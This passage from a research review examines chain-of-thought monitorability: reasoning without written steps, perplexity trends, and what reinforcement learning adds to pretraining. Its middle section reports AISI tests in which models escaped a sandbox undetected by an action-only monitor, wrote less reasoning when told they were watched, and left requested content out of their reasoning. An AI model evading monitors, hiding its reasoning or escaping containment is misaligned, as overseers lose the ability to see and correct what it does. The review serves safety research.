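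OpenAI had described a test of controllability earlier in the year, in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. The test has more than 13,000 tasks, each a problem from an existing benchmark with an added instruction about the reasoning, such as to avoid certain keywords or use only lowercase letters. The score is the share of reasoning texts that follow the instruction. Thirteen reasoning models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. Their reasoning often included a remark that it was breaking the instruction, but continued to break it.

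In that earlier work, reinforcement learning reduced controllability. The score of one open model with 7 billion weights fell by more than a factor of ten as it trained on mathematics. The November finding that reinforcement learning can increase controllability doesn't necessarily contradict this, because the effect may depend on what developers reward. A model rewarded only for correct maths gets no reward for following instructions about style, but frontier developers train on a much wider range of tasks, some of which may reward following such instructions.

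Perplexity and architecture matter more for the argument from pretraining, because they affect the model before any reward does. Every developer tries to lower perplexity. If doing so also improves reasoning without written steps, developers will get more of this latent reasoning without choosing it.

### Three minutes without writing

In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues measured how much models can do without written steps. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, knowledge, software tool use and questions relevant to safety. They used prompts and restrictions on the output format to stop the models from writing any reasoning before they answered.

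For each question, the researchers estimated how long a person would take with a calculator, pencil and paper. They then fitted a curve to each model's results:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b ln t))

Here t is the human time, p is the model's chance of success, and a and b are numbers chosen to fit the data. The model's time horizon is the value of t at which p is 50%, which is e^(a/b). For example, if the horizon is three minutes and b is 1, the model would solve 75% of one-minute tasks and 25% of nine-minute tasks.

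GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes. Across the models, the horizon had doubled every 373 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 167 to 691 days. Doubling times for separate subject areas ranged from 246 to 387 days. If the central trend continued, the horizon would reach about seven minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

Claude Opus 4.7 estimated some of the human times, which were not available for every benchmark. Ward and colleagues therefore also measured difficulty in a way that didn't depend on human times. They gave each question eight times to o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025, and counted the tokens in its shortest successful chain of reasoning. By this measure, GPT-5.5 could answer questions without written steps that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens, and this figure had doubled every 437 days. The interval was narrower, 341 to 571 days,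 partly because it left out uncertainty in the token counts. Because the two measures agree, the trend is less likely to come from poor estimates of human speed.

The work extends an earlier test by Ryan Greenblatt. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (2025), Greenblatt estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes on mathematics alone, and that the horizon was doubling every nine months. He also found that models did substantially better when the prompt repeated the problem. Repetition adds no written reasoning, but it gives the model more positions at which to compute. A test that states each problem once may therefore underestimate what a model can do.

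Ward and colleagues likewise treat their figures as a lower bound. Reasoning models rarely have to answer immediately in training, so the test may put them at a disadvantage. A model might also learn to hide reasoning in text that looks innocent, which the test would miss. But some questions require factual knowledge, so part of the measured ability is memory.

The three-minute horizon describes which tasks a model can complete, not how much hidden reasoning it does. Two tasks that take a person equally long can need very different amounts of sequential computation. A person doing long multiplication has to work digit by digit, while a model can compute many partial products in parallel. A person may spend most of the time on a geometry problem looking for the right method, which a model may recognise immediately from similar problems in its training text.

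### Forty minutes with Astra

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published newer results on 2 December 2026. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. The evidence comes from tests AISI ran before developers released their models (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

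The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out its working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The best of the models AISI had tested before solved problems that would take about six minutes.

The increase from six minutes to 40 is nearly sevenfold, or about 2.7 doublings. It would have taken almost three years at the pace Ward and colleagues measured, and about two at the faster pace Greenblatt found for mathematics. The 40-minute figure isn't directly comparable with GPT-5.5's three minutes, because AISI used only mathematics and timed its problems by the speed of strong students. But the six-minute and 40-minute figures come from the same test, so the increase doesn't depend on comparing different methods.

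Better pretraining may explain some of the jump, but OpenAI also reportedly built Astra with recurrent depth. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers think the model does less of its reasoning in visible text. The result doesn't show how much pretraining and recurrent depth each contributed.

AISI also asked models to leave specified content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still struggled to keep doing it when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. The test used explicit instructions, so it doesn't show how often models leave things out on their own. There is some evidence that models pay attention to whether their reasoning is being read. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in one test that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought, and OpenAI found that its agents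 wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. A model that is better at answering without a chain of thought loses less performance when it writes less reasoning.

In a further experiment, models tried to escape from a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can do, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos refused to try. Because the monitor never saw any reasoning, the result is weak evidence about how much of the planning the model could have done without writing. But it does make monitoring actions harder to rely on as a substitute for reading the reasoning.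 The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful when misbehaviour is hard to conceal or takes a lot of reasoning.

### How much writing still adds

Models can do far more when they write out their reasoning. Ward and colleagues gave o3-mini, a small model from early 2025, eight attempts at each question with written reasoning. It solved nearly every question that much newer and larger models could solve without writing.

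A 17,000-token solution to a hard competition problem is over eleven times as long as the 1,500-token horizon. Token counts include a lot of wording and repetition, so a model doesn't need eleven times as much hidden computation to solve such a problem. But GPT-5.5 would still have to compress most of the written work into one pass, and the tests suggest that it usually can't.

Growth rates point the same way. Ward and colleagues compare their trend with a doubling time of 182 days for software tasks on which models may write out their reasoning, from a study by Kwa and colleagues. Suppose both trends continue. The ratio between the two task lengths then doubles every

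1 / (1/182 − 1/373) ≈ 355 days

The length of task a model can do without writing doubles about once a year, but the multiple by which writing extends that length also doubles about once a year. Ward and colleagues say the trends with and without writing separated after GPT-4, because most gains since then have come from written reasoning.

This calculation is rough because the two trends come from different kinds of task, and the interval for the no-CoT trend includes doubling times shorter than 182 days, which would mean the gap is closing. Astra may also have narrowed the gap, since a sevenfold rise in what a model can do without written steps would outpace the trend with written steps unless performance with written steps jumped at the same time.

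A model that can do more steps without writing them down also does better when it writes out its reasoning. If a problem takes 60 small steps and a model can reliably do three at a time without writing, it has to write 20 lines. A better-pretrained model that can do six at a time needs only ten. If each line has a 99% chance of being right, the chance of a correct solution rises from about 82% to 90%. The better-pretrained model can also solve a six-step problem without writing anything. But a monitor reading its solution to the long problem sees ten intermediate results instead of 20.

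This example shows why the argument from pretraining can hold even as the written record becomes less informative. A large ratio gives a developer who wants the most capable system a good reason to keep using text, but someone who wants to catch a model planning something harmful cares about the absolute amount it can do without writing. Ward and colleagues think three minutes might be enough for a single decision, such as whether a situation looks like a test, but probably not for complex plans to gain power. Twenty-five minutes would allow much more, and Astra already exceeds that on mathematics.

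### What perplexity can and cannot explain

In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (LessWrong, 5 December 2026), the pseudonymous writer draganover collects evidence that a base model's perplexity correlates strongly with what the finished model can do without written steps. Draganover concludes that lowering perplexity reliably increases this ability and so makes models harder to monitor, and that architectural changes such as Astra's reported looping can increase it further. Draganover wants every frontier developer to publish how its base models' perplexities relate to their time horizons without chain of thought, as OpenAI did in its November study.

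OpenAI has also proposed using perplexity to help set the pace of AI development. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki argues that most modern AI methods harness an intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of data, and therefore wants developers to compare perplexities and use them in shared safety standards. If draganover is right, a limit on perplexity might slow the growth of both hidden reasoning and overall capability.

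The correlation is useful for forecasting because a developer can measure perplexity before training a model to reason or follow instructions. A sharp fall in perplexity is an early warning that the finished model may do more reasoning without writing it down. The example of Anna's train also shows a plausible way that better prediction could improve hidden reasoning, but a correlation across models can't show how much of the improvement comes from this. Larger models usually have more layers, which allow longer calculations in one pass, and more weights, which help them predict facts and wording, so their hidden reasoning and perplexity could improve for partly separate reasons.

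Saunshi and colleagues trained looped models that reasoned about as well as ordinary models of the same depth, despite having worse perplexity. Two models with equal perplexity may therefore have quite different no-CoT capabilities if their architectures differ. If a limit covered only perplexity, a developer could still add passes through the model's layers.

OpenAI's published perplexities are also consistent with other causes. On his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although they were released almost three years apart. Perplexity began improving again with GPT-5.3 and fell sharply between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. If perplexity alone determined how well a model answers without written steps, GPT-5.2 should do little better than GPT-4 under that restriction. A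 clear advantage for GPT-5.2 would mean that later training, or something else about the model, had improved its hidden reasoning. Astra appeared while perplexity was falling, so its 40-minute result could reflect better prediction, a new architecture or both.

The measurements have problems too. Models divide text into tokens differently, which changes the average loss per token. If two models have the same total loss of 100 on a passage, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 80, their log-perplexities are 1.0 and 1.25. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for such a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. OpenAI also measured perplexity on a small amount of unseen code, which might exaggerate the improvement because newer models train more heavily on code.

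Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, avoided the first problem by adjusting for tokenisation, and tested the second by measuring perplexity on web text, code and other material. The choice of text made little difference. Ivanov then used the base model's log-perplexity and the finished model's release date to predict the scores of 19 open reasoning models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. At a fixed perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the rate of 13.3 points a year for the best open models.

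So these models would still improve at roughly half the pace if perplexity stopped improving. Ivanov measured general capability in models trained to reason in writing, so much of the remaining progress could come from better use of written steps. Repeating the analysis with no-CoT scores instead of the index would show how much of the growth in hidden reasoning continues when prediction does not improve. It would still measure only what models are able to do, and Ward and colleagues note that some models write out their reasoning when they don't need to.

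## What reinforcement learning adds and what it inherits

Much of the progress that perplexity doesn't explain probably comes from reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, a model writes its own attempts at a task, and training makes it more likely to write the kinds that earn a reward. So far, this has worked well only on models that could already solve some of the problems. If reward alone could teach a model to reason, the head start that human text gives written reasoning would shrink as developers spent more on RL.

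### One round of reward

The best-documented example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The Chinese company DeepSeek made it by applying RL directly to a base model, without first training it on worked solutions. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the procedure:

1. The model writes 16 attempts at each question. It samples tokens from its own probabilities, so the attempts differ.
2. A program checks each final answer. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, whatever the steps before it look like.
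3. Each attempt gets an "advantage", which is its reward minus the average reward of the 16, divided by their standard deviation.
4. Training raises the probability of every token in the attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it in the others, in proportion to the advantage.

DeepSeek also rewarded attempts that followed a set format, and limited how much each update could change the model. The run took 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, with about 5.3 million attempts in total.

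Suppose four of 16 attempts at 24 × 17 end in 408. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. The reward doesn't show which tokens made an attempt succeed, so training raises the probability of every token in a right attempt, including filler. Comparing attempts at the same question corrects much of this. If three of the four right attempts split 17 into 10 and 7, and only three of the twelve wrong ones do, the advantages of the split add up to 3 × 1.73 − 3 × 0.58, or about 3.5, and the model will use it more often. If half of the right attempts and half of the wrong ones begin with "Let me see", the sum is zero and the phrase stays about as common as before.

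When all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem, so the result depends heavily on the base model. The half-trained model in the earlier arithmetic example gave the line "24 × 17 = 240 + 168 = 408" a probability of about 0.0023, so it would write it once in about 430 tries. A model with random weights and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would write the same six tokens once in 10³⁰ tries. It could reach 408 in other ways, but 5.3 million attempts are far too few to find a long solution by chance.

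DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from a large base model that solved 15.6% of the problems on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). At that rate, 16 attempts at a problem would include a right answer about 93% of the time. By the end of training, the model solved 77.9%.

DeepSeek had tried the same thing on two smaller base models, with 7 billion and 16 billion weights, but their AIME scores never improved meaningfully, and their answers became repetitive as they got longer. Size can't be the whole explanation, because RL later worked on Qwen2-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. It reached 22.3% on the AIME, compared with 7.9% for the version its makers had tuned without this kind of RL. DeepSeek chose that model because it came out in August 2024, before the first reasoning model, OpenAI's o1, so its training data could not have included traces from such models.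 Its improvement is good evidence that RL can produce long written reasoning in a base model that never saw those traces.

### How much a reward can teach

A pass-or-fail check gives little information, especially when success is rare. If a model succeeds with probability p, one check gives at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits on average. When the model fails 999 times in a thousand, one more failure is hardly news.

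| Success rate | Most information per attempt | Chance that 16 attempts include both right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | almost 100% |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 81% |
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 15% |
| 0.1% | 0.011 bits | 1.6% |

Text gives a model far more information than a pass-or-fail check on its attempts. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates in Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that a token offers up to 16 bits at the start of pretraining and about 3 once the model has learned to predict text fairly well. At that later stage, a written solution of 1,000 tokens offers around 3,000 bits. That is 3,000 times the most that a check on an attempt of the same length can give, and about 37,000 times what the check gives when the model succeeds 1% of the time. Attempts are often longer than this. Ord takes 10,000 tokens as typical for hard reasoning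 problems and a million as a reasonable guess for long software tasks, and each attempt still ends in a single pass or fail.

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* applies the same reasoning to whole training runs. At one bit per attempt, the checks used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero supplied at most 5.3 million bits. At Ord's rate, that is about as much as 1.8 million tokens of text would supply, whereas leading models learn from tens of trillions of tokens.

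Thinking Machines, an AI company, also tested whether storing so little information takes many weights. Its researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion weights, on about 10,000 competition problems with 32 attempts at each. They adjusted all the weights in one version, and in another they froze them and trained a small add-on with 3 million numbers. Both versions learned equally well. The company predicts that a small add-on would also reproduce DeepSeek-R1-Zero's results, which would mean that RL makes a small change to a very large inherited model.

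These figures exaggerate the advantage of text, because many of its bits have nothing to do with solving problems. Ord's example is the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. Checking an answer, by contrast, always gives information about the task. Ord also points out that the number of bits is only an upper limit on what a model could learn, and that developers can give partial credit.

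*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post responding to Ord's argument, notes that RL often brings strong gains within a few dozen steps or fewer, which pretraining never does. Developers can also train a model to imitate its own successful attempts, which supplies a target at every token, but this usually works less well than rewarding those attempts. The post's explanation is that the few bits RL provides are all about the task, whereas most of the bits from imitation are about reproducing incidental details.

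The amount of information a model needs from reward also depends on where it starts. Singling out a method that the base model uses once in a thousand attempts takes about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000). Singling out a line that a random model would write once in 10³⁰ attempts takes about 100 bits, and reward would supply almost none of them because random attempts would practically never succeed. A few million bits can therefore greatly change how a model uses what it knows, but they could not teach it English and algebra.

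### New reasoning or better selection

If reward only selects among things the base model can already do, reinforcement learning (RL) can't take the model beyond what pretraining supplied. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that RL as developers then practised it was limited in this way. They compared base models with their RL-trained versions using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. The models had between 7 and 32 billion weights, and the mathematics problems ranged from grade-school exercises to the AIME.

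The RL models were clearly better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its RL version by about 9% at 128 attempts.

An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen:

| | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | pass@1 | pass@128 |
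|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 2% | 11% | 96% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

RL has made the model much more dependable on the first problem, and it has lost a rare approach that worked on the second.

With so many attempts, some right answers could be lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the grade-school problems that the models solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had solved 25 of these problems, and 24 had at least one solution with valid reasoning. They also found that the base models gave a fairly high probability to the solutions the RL models wrote.

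By contrast, learning from a stronger model's written solutions did extend what a model could solve. DeepSeek's results are consistent with this. A base model with 32 billion weights reached 47.0% on the AIME after more than 10,000 steps of RL, and 72.6% after training on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. Those solutions included steps the base model would rarely have found on its own.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found a similar pattern in 29 grade-school problems that a model with 1.5 billion weights got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The base model already solved them 23.5% of the time on a single try, and it solved all 29 within 64 tries. Short runs mostly taught the model to present its answers properly. But when the researchers continued training for 2,000 steps beyond an apparent plateau, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8% even on a lenient score,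 so longer training seems to have also added some reasoning.

Length of training is one of the main points in dispute. Yue and colleagues tested published models, some of which had had little RL, such as a coding model trained for 832 steps on 12,000 problems. ProRL, a 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues, argued that much longer training lets a model solve some problems that the base model could not solve even with extensive sampling. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* likewise holds that more RL lets models do tasks they could not do before, even with unlimited computation when answering, although it calls the data on how RL scales thin.

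Researchers had not settled the question by October 2026. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) compared several explanations on hard competition problems. It describes the question as still debated and attributes the gain to a few decisions that the base model would not have made. A few such decisions could matter a great deal. In the windmill problem, for example, one good choice at the start leads to a short proof. If the base model would make that choice once in ten thousand attempts, the ability is in a sense inherited, but a user who asks once will almost certainly not see it.

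### Experiments with a known pretraining corpus

Nobody can list all the reasoning in a real pretraining corpus, so it is hard to prove that reinforcement learning has added a new skill. Several teams have avoided this problem by creating the corpus themselves.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained models with 100 million weights on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems that each required two to ten arithmetic operations. They then applied RL with problems of different lengths and counted a solution as correct only if both its steps and its final answer were right.

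On problems of up to ten operations, RL raised the score for a single attempt but not for 128 attempts, which matches what Yue and colleagues had seen. On longer problems it could raise both, and it did so consistently when the training problems had 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve occasionally. RL on these also helped with problems of 15 to 20 operations, where the base model almost always failed. Gains at 128 attempts reached 42% across the experiments. Both camps may therefore be right about the problems they tested. Standard mathematics benchmarks resemble material that pretraining covers heavily, which leaves little for RL to add.

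The same team varied how much of the pretraining text was about a second setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. The text about this setting contained only two-operation problems. When it made up 0% or 0.1% of the corpus, RL failed to carry the model's reasoning over to the new setting, although half of the RL problems were set there. When it made up 1%, RL succeeded on problems of up to 20 operations. RL can therefore teach a model to solve much longer problems in a setting than it saw in pretraining, but it needs a small amount of pretraining text about that setting to build on.

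*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) reports stronger evidence that reward can create new reasoning strategies. They pretrained a small transformer on chains of symbol replacements, such as turning "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a". In the RL stage, the model had to reduce a long string to a single symbol within 256 tokens, and the reward depended only on that final symbol. At the harder levels, doing one replacement at a time took too many tokens.

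The base model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 tries per problem. After RL, it could solve problems at those levels within 16 tries. Its pretraining data contained only single replacements, but during RL it learned to combine them, for example turning "bae" straight into "a", and it reused the combinations on other problems.

The researchers also trained a copy of the model to imitate its own successful attempts. The copy learned faster at first but then stopped improving, because successful attempts can contain invalid shortcuts, which imitation also copies. RL suppressed shortcuts that were common in failed attempts at the same problem.

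The outcome still depended on the structure of the pretraining text. The combined steps appeared reliably only if the text contained runs of consecutive reductions. A model pretrained on about the same number of reductions, scattered among other operations, did much worse. Besides facts about single steps, models needed examples of how steps follow one another, which proofs and worked solutions supply.

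The team repeated the main experiment with logic circuits on Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights. After RL, it solved 57 of 160 problems that were too long to solve one step at a time, with 16 tries at each. Before RL, it rarely solved any, even with 1,024 tries. In seven of nine circuits, the trained model also correctly applied a simplification that it had not been shown or required to use.

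In both experiments, however, the problems were hard mainly because of the token limit. The base models could do the individual steps but didn't have enough tokens to write them all out. Learning to combine steps under such a limit is a real gain, but a narrower one than learning to find the idea behind a proof.

### Whether a better base makes reward work better

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, varied the amount of pretraining and the amount of RL separately, which is too expensive to do with large language models. They used chess. Their models, with 5 million to 1 billion weights, first learned to predict moves in human games, then trained on examples of considering several lines of play, and finally practised on puzzles with a known best answer. For puzzles of middling difficulty, the results fit the formula

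R = f(L) + g × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀)

Here R is the share of puzzles solved in one attempt, L is the model's loss at the end of pretraining, C is the computation spent on RL, and C₀ is a fixed reference amount. The term f(L) is the score when C equals C₀, and g is the gain from each tenfold increase in C. A lower pretraining loss predicted a higher score after RL, with a rank correlation of up to 0.99 in absolute value. The gain g tended to be larger for models that had trained on more games.

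The second result is the most relevant to the head start from pretraining. Suppose a well-pretrained model gains 8 points from each tenfold increase in RL and a poorly pretrained one gains 5. After a hundredfold increase, the gap between them has grown by 6 points, so RL would have widened the difference that pretraining made. The gap can't keep growing indefinitely, because the better model will eventually solve nearly everything, and Shen and colleagues saw the gains flatten on easy puzzles.

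On those easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves the model already favoured. On hard puzzles, it sometimes promoted correct moves that had started with a probability below 5%, but it also strengthened wrong moves. These mixed results help explain why researchers studying different problems reach different conclusions about what RL does.

Chess games contain no explanations, so the study shows the value of pretraining in general more than the value of pretraining on written reasoning. The team therefore ran a smaller test with a language model of 1 billion weights, pretrained on up to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. Again, versions with more pretraining improved faster during RL and scored higher after it.

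### How much computation now goes to reinforcement learning

At the start of 2025, RL was a small part of training. In January, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the amount spent on it was "small for all players", as quoted in the newsletter Signal to Noise. In June, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* still described spending on RL as generally small compared with pretraining. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* noted that xAI's later announcement of Grok 4 seemed to imply equal spending on the two stages.

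The figures for 2026 are higher but less certain. In January, Kourabi and Patel (2026) wrote in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that laboratories were "laser focused" on scaling the computation for RL. The newsletter Signal to Noise put the share of frontier training computation that goes to post-training at 80%, but post-training covers everything after pretraining, not only RL. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article by the marketing firm Digital Applied, reports that the software company Cursor used more computation on RL for its coding model Composer 1.5 than had gone into pretraining the base, though a specialised coding model may well get an unusually large share of RL. Kantrowitz (2026) reports in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* that Scale AI, which supplies training data to DeepMind and Meta among others, is also now working mostly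 on RL.

It seems safe to say that RL has gone from using little compute to using an amount comparable with pretraining, and that in some models it now uses more. A more exact figure would need disclosures from the largest laboratories and depend on whether they counted arithmetic operations or time on chips. The two measures differ because models generate RL attempts one token at a time, which leaves much of a chip idle. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that pretraining uses 15% to 35% of a chip's peak speed and RL only 5% to 20%. At the midpoints of those ranges, a developer who did the same number of operations in both stages would spend two thirds of the chip time on RL.

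A training stage's share of the computation is a poor guide to its share of what the model learns. If pretraining and RL each processed 10 trillion tokens, each would use about half of the computation. At 3 bits per token, the pretraining text would provide 30 trillion bits. If each RL attempt were 10,000 tokens long, there would be a billion attempts, each providing at most one bit. RL would therefore supply at most about 0.003% of the information.

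That tiny percentage is equally misleading, because it understates RL's contribution. RL raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero's AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9%, so it accounts for most of the final score on that test. But without pretraining there would have been hardly any right answers to reward. Each stage makes the other more useful, so there is no sensible way to divide the credit between them.

A large RL budget can be a sign of a strong base model. In the experiments on chess, the best share of computation for RL rose with the total budget, from about 20% for a model with 50 million weights to 28% for one with 680 million, because extra pretraining helped less once the base was good. But *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) uses a simplified mathematical model in which the best split always gives pretraining the largest share, and the best share for RL first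 rises with the budget and later falls. Neither result covers budgets close to those of frontier developers, so they can't show whether a share of 80% would be too high.

### When reward builds on the head start

Present evidence suggests that more RL mostly builds on the advantage that pretraining on text gives to written reasoning. RL works only if the model sometimes succeeds, and a model pretrained on worked solutions can succeed in writing from the start. A model reasoning in latent states must first reach a workable success rate some other way, and the methods that have done this so far also relied on written solutions.

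Developers have also responded to harder RL tasks by adding more text. In mid-training, before RL begins, they train the model on examples of the behaviour they plan to reward. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* explains that without such examples, almost no attempt at a hard task would succeed. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, models did 10.8% better on the hardest problems when a fixed amount of compute was split between mid-training and RL than when all of it went to RL.

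The advantage could still shrink in narrow fields where answers are easy to check. A developer can start with problems the model solves occasionally, train the model until it solves them reliably, and move on to harder ones. Each round builds on abilities from earlier rounds, so after many rounds human text may explain little of what the model does on those problems. It would still explain most of what the model can do elsewhere. Ord expects RL to deepen ability in the areas developers train but add little breadth, which pretraining supplied by covering every subject people write about.

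In the analytical model of training stages, the best share for RL grows when the intermediate steps in the training data contain more errors. Practice with reward could also teach a model how to search for a proof, which published mathematics seldom shows. That skill would then depend less on human writing.

Finally, the head start from pretraining matters less once a competing model can begin RL with a similar success rate. A looped model can do this because it learns from the same text. If a latent chain reached the same point, checking one of its attempts would provide as much information as checking an attempt by a model that reasons in writing. Pretraining would have determined which model was ready for RL first, but later results would depend on whether RL improves written or latent steps faster.

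## Whether reward favours written or latent steps

A check on the final answer works the same way whether a model reached it through words or through vectors, which is the basis for the claim in Arike's list that latent steps are at no particular disadvantage in the later stages of training. However, the standard method of reinforcement learning improves a model's steps by making some more probable and others less so. Written steps already have probabilities, but the vectors of a latent chain do not, so researchers have had to invent substitutes.

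### What a reward can adjust

Let x be a question, c₁, …, c_N the tokens of a written solution, y the answer, and A the advantage of the attempt. RL raises the average reward J by following the policy gradient:

∇J = average over attempts of A × ∇ log π

log π = Σᵢ log p(cᵢ | x, c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁) + log p(y | x, c₁, …, c_N)

Here π is the probability of the whole attempt, and every written token has its own term in the sum. Suppose two attempts at 24 × 17 are identical until one writes 24 × 7 = 168 and the other writes 24 × 7 = 178. Only the first reaches the right answer, so training makes 168 more probable at that point and 178 less probable.

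In a latent chain such as Coconut, the question and the earlier vectors completely determine the next one. The sum over steps disappears, which leaves

log π = log p(y | x, h₁, …, h_T)

Sixteen attempts at the same question then contain the same vectors and can differ only in the sampled answer, so comparing them can't show whether a different chain would have worked better. Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* that a developer could still send the gradient from the answer back through all the vectors, but that this takes a lot of memory. It would also be a reward-weighted version of the outcome supervision that taught GPT-2 almost nothing in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

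The usual solution is to add random noise to each vector. If the model computes h and the noise turns it into h̃, then with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ,

log p(h̃) = −‖h̃ − h‖² / 2σ² + a constant

The noise lets training use the reward to adjust the vector. For example, the model might set one of its numbers to 1.0, and noise might change it to 1.3 in an attempt that succeeds and to 0.8 in one that fails. Training then moves the model's value towards 1.3 and away from 0.8, so both attempts raise it.

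The formula applies equally to noisy vectors and tokens, but the alternatives the model tries are very different. When a model samples a token, it chooses among continuations that pretraining has made plausible, such as 168 and 178. Noise moves a vector in a random direction among thousands, and most of those directions probably don't correspond to any sensible change in the calculation. Pretraining on text therefore helps written reasoning during RL as well as before it, because it leads the model to sample steps worth trying.

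Sampling the answer adds more randomness, because a good latent chain can still end in a wrong answer. *Latent Thought Credit* (2026) deals with this by holding one latent thought fixed, sampling several answers from it and averaging their rewards. If one thought leads to six right answers out of eight and another leads to two, the first gets the credit even if its first sampled answer was wrong.

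### Mixing tokens instead of choosing one

Several methods take their alternatives from the vocabulary. Butt and colleagues feed a weighted blend of token embeddings back into the model, as Soft Thinking does, but add noise. They call these inputs soft tokens. If the model gives 168 a probability of 0.6 and 178 a probability of 0.4, the next input is 60% of the embedding for 168 and 40% of the embedding for 178, plus noise. The method needs no written solutions, and its training used chains of up to 512 steps, compared with six in Coconut.

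The soft-token experiments started from Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights and a Qwen model with 3 billion, all pretrained on text and tuned to follow instructions. With one attempt per problem, training with soft tokens and with ordinary tokens gave similar results in most comparisons. With 32 attempts, soft-token training usually did better. After soft-token training on competition problems, the smaller Llama solved 82.2% of the MATH-500 set within 32 attempts, compared with 78.7% after ordinary RL. But it had solved 82.0% before any RL, so the soft tokens mostly preserved variety that ordinary RL removed.

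The models also did best when they switched back to ordinary tokens at test time, so latent training in this experiment was a gentler way to improve written reasoning. A variant with almost no mixing, in which each input was close to a single token's embedding plus noise, did about as well, so the noise may matter more than the mixture. *Learning to Reason with Mixture of Tokens* (2025) likewise uses mixtures mainly to widen exploration during training, and its finished model writes normally.

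In *Hybrid Latent Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Jin and colleagues (2025) kept the sampled token and blended a mixture into it. A learned gate sets the proportions, starting with almost all token and adding more of the mixture during training. Because the model still samples a token at every step, the ordinary policy gradient applies. Text-pretrained Qwen2.5 models trained this way averaged 61.7% on five science and mathematics benchmarks at 1.5 billion weights and 70.0% at 3 billion, compared with 60.7% and 69.1% for ordinary RL with GRPO, the procedure DeepSeek used. The gain was larger on questions that required looking up facts in supplied documents, where the smaller model scored 33.7% instead of 26.1%.

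Their comparison of inputs is more informative than the averages. When the researchers fed back the raw vector from the last layer, as Coconut does, the model wrote nonsense and earned no reward, so RL had no signal to learn from. When they fed back only the mixture, without a sampled token, training went well for a few hundred steps before the reward collapsed and only slowly recovered. A text-pretrained model has learned to process inputs that resemble token embeddings, and the further an input departs from them, the harder it is for RL to get started.

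### The strongest result for latent steps

*Latent-GRPO* (2026) reports the best evidence that reward can favour latent reasoning. It also uses mixtures of token embeddings, but first trains the model on compressed versions of written solutions. On four hard benchmarks, two versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one latent and one written, compared as follows:

| | Before RL | After RL | Average length after RL |
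|---|---|---|---|
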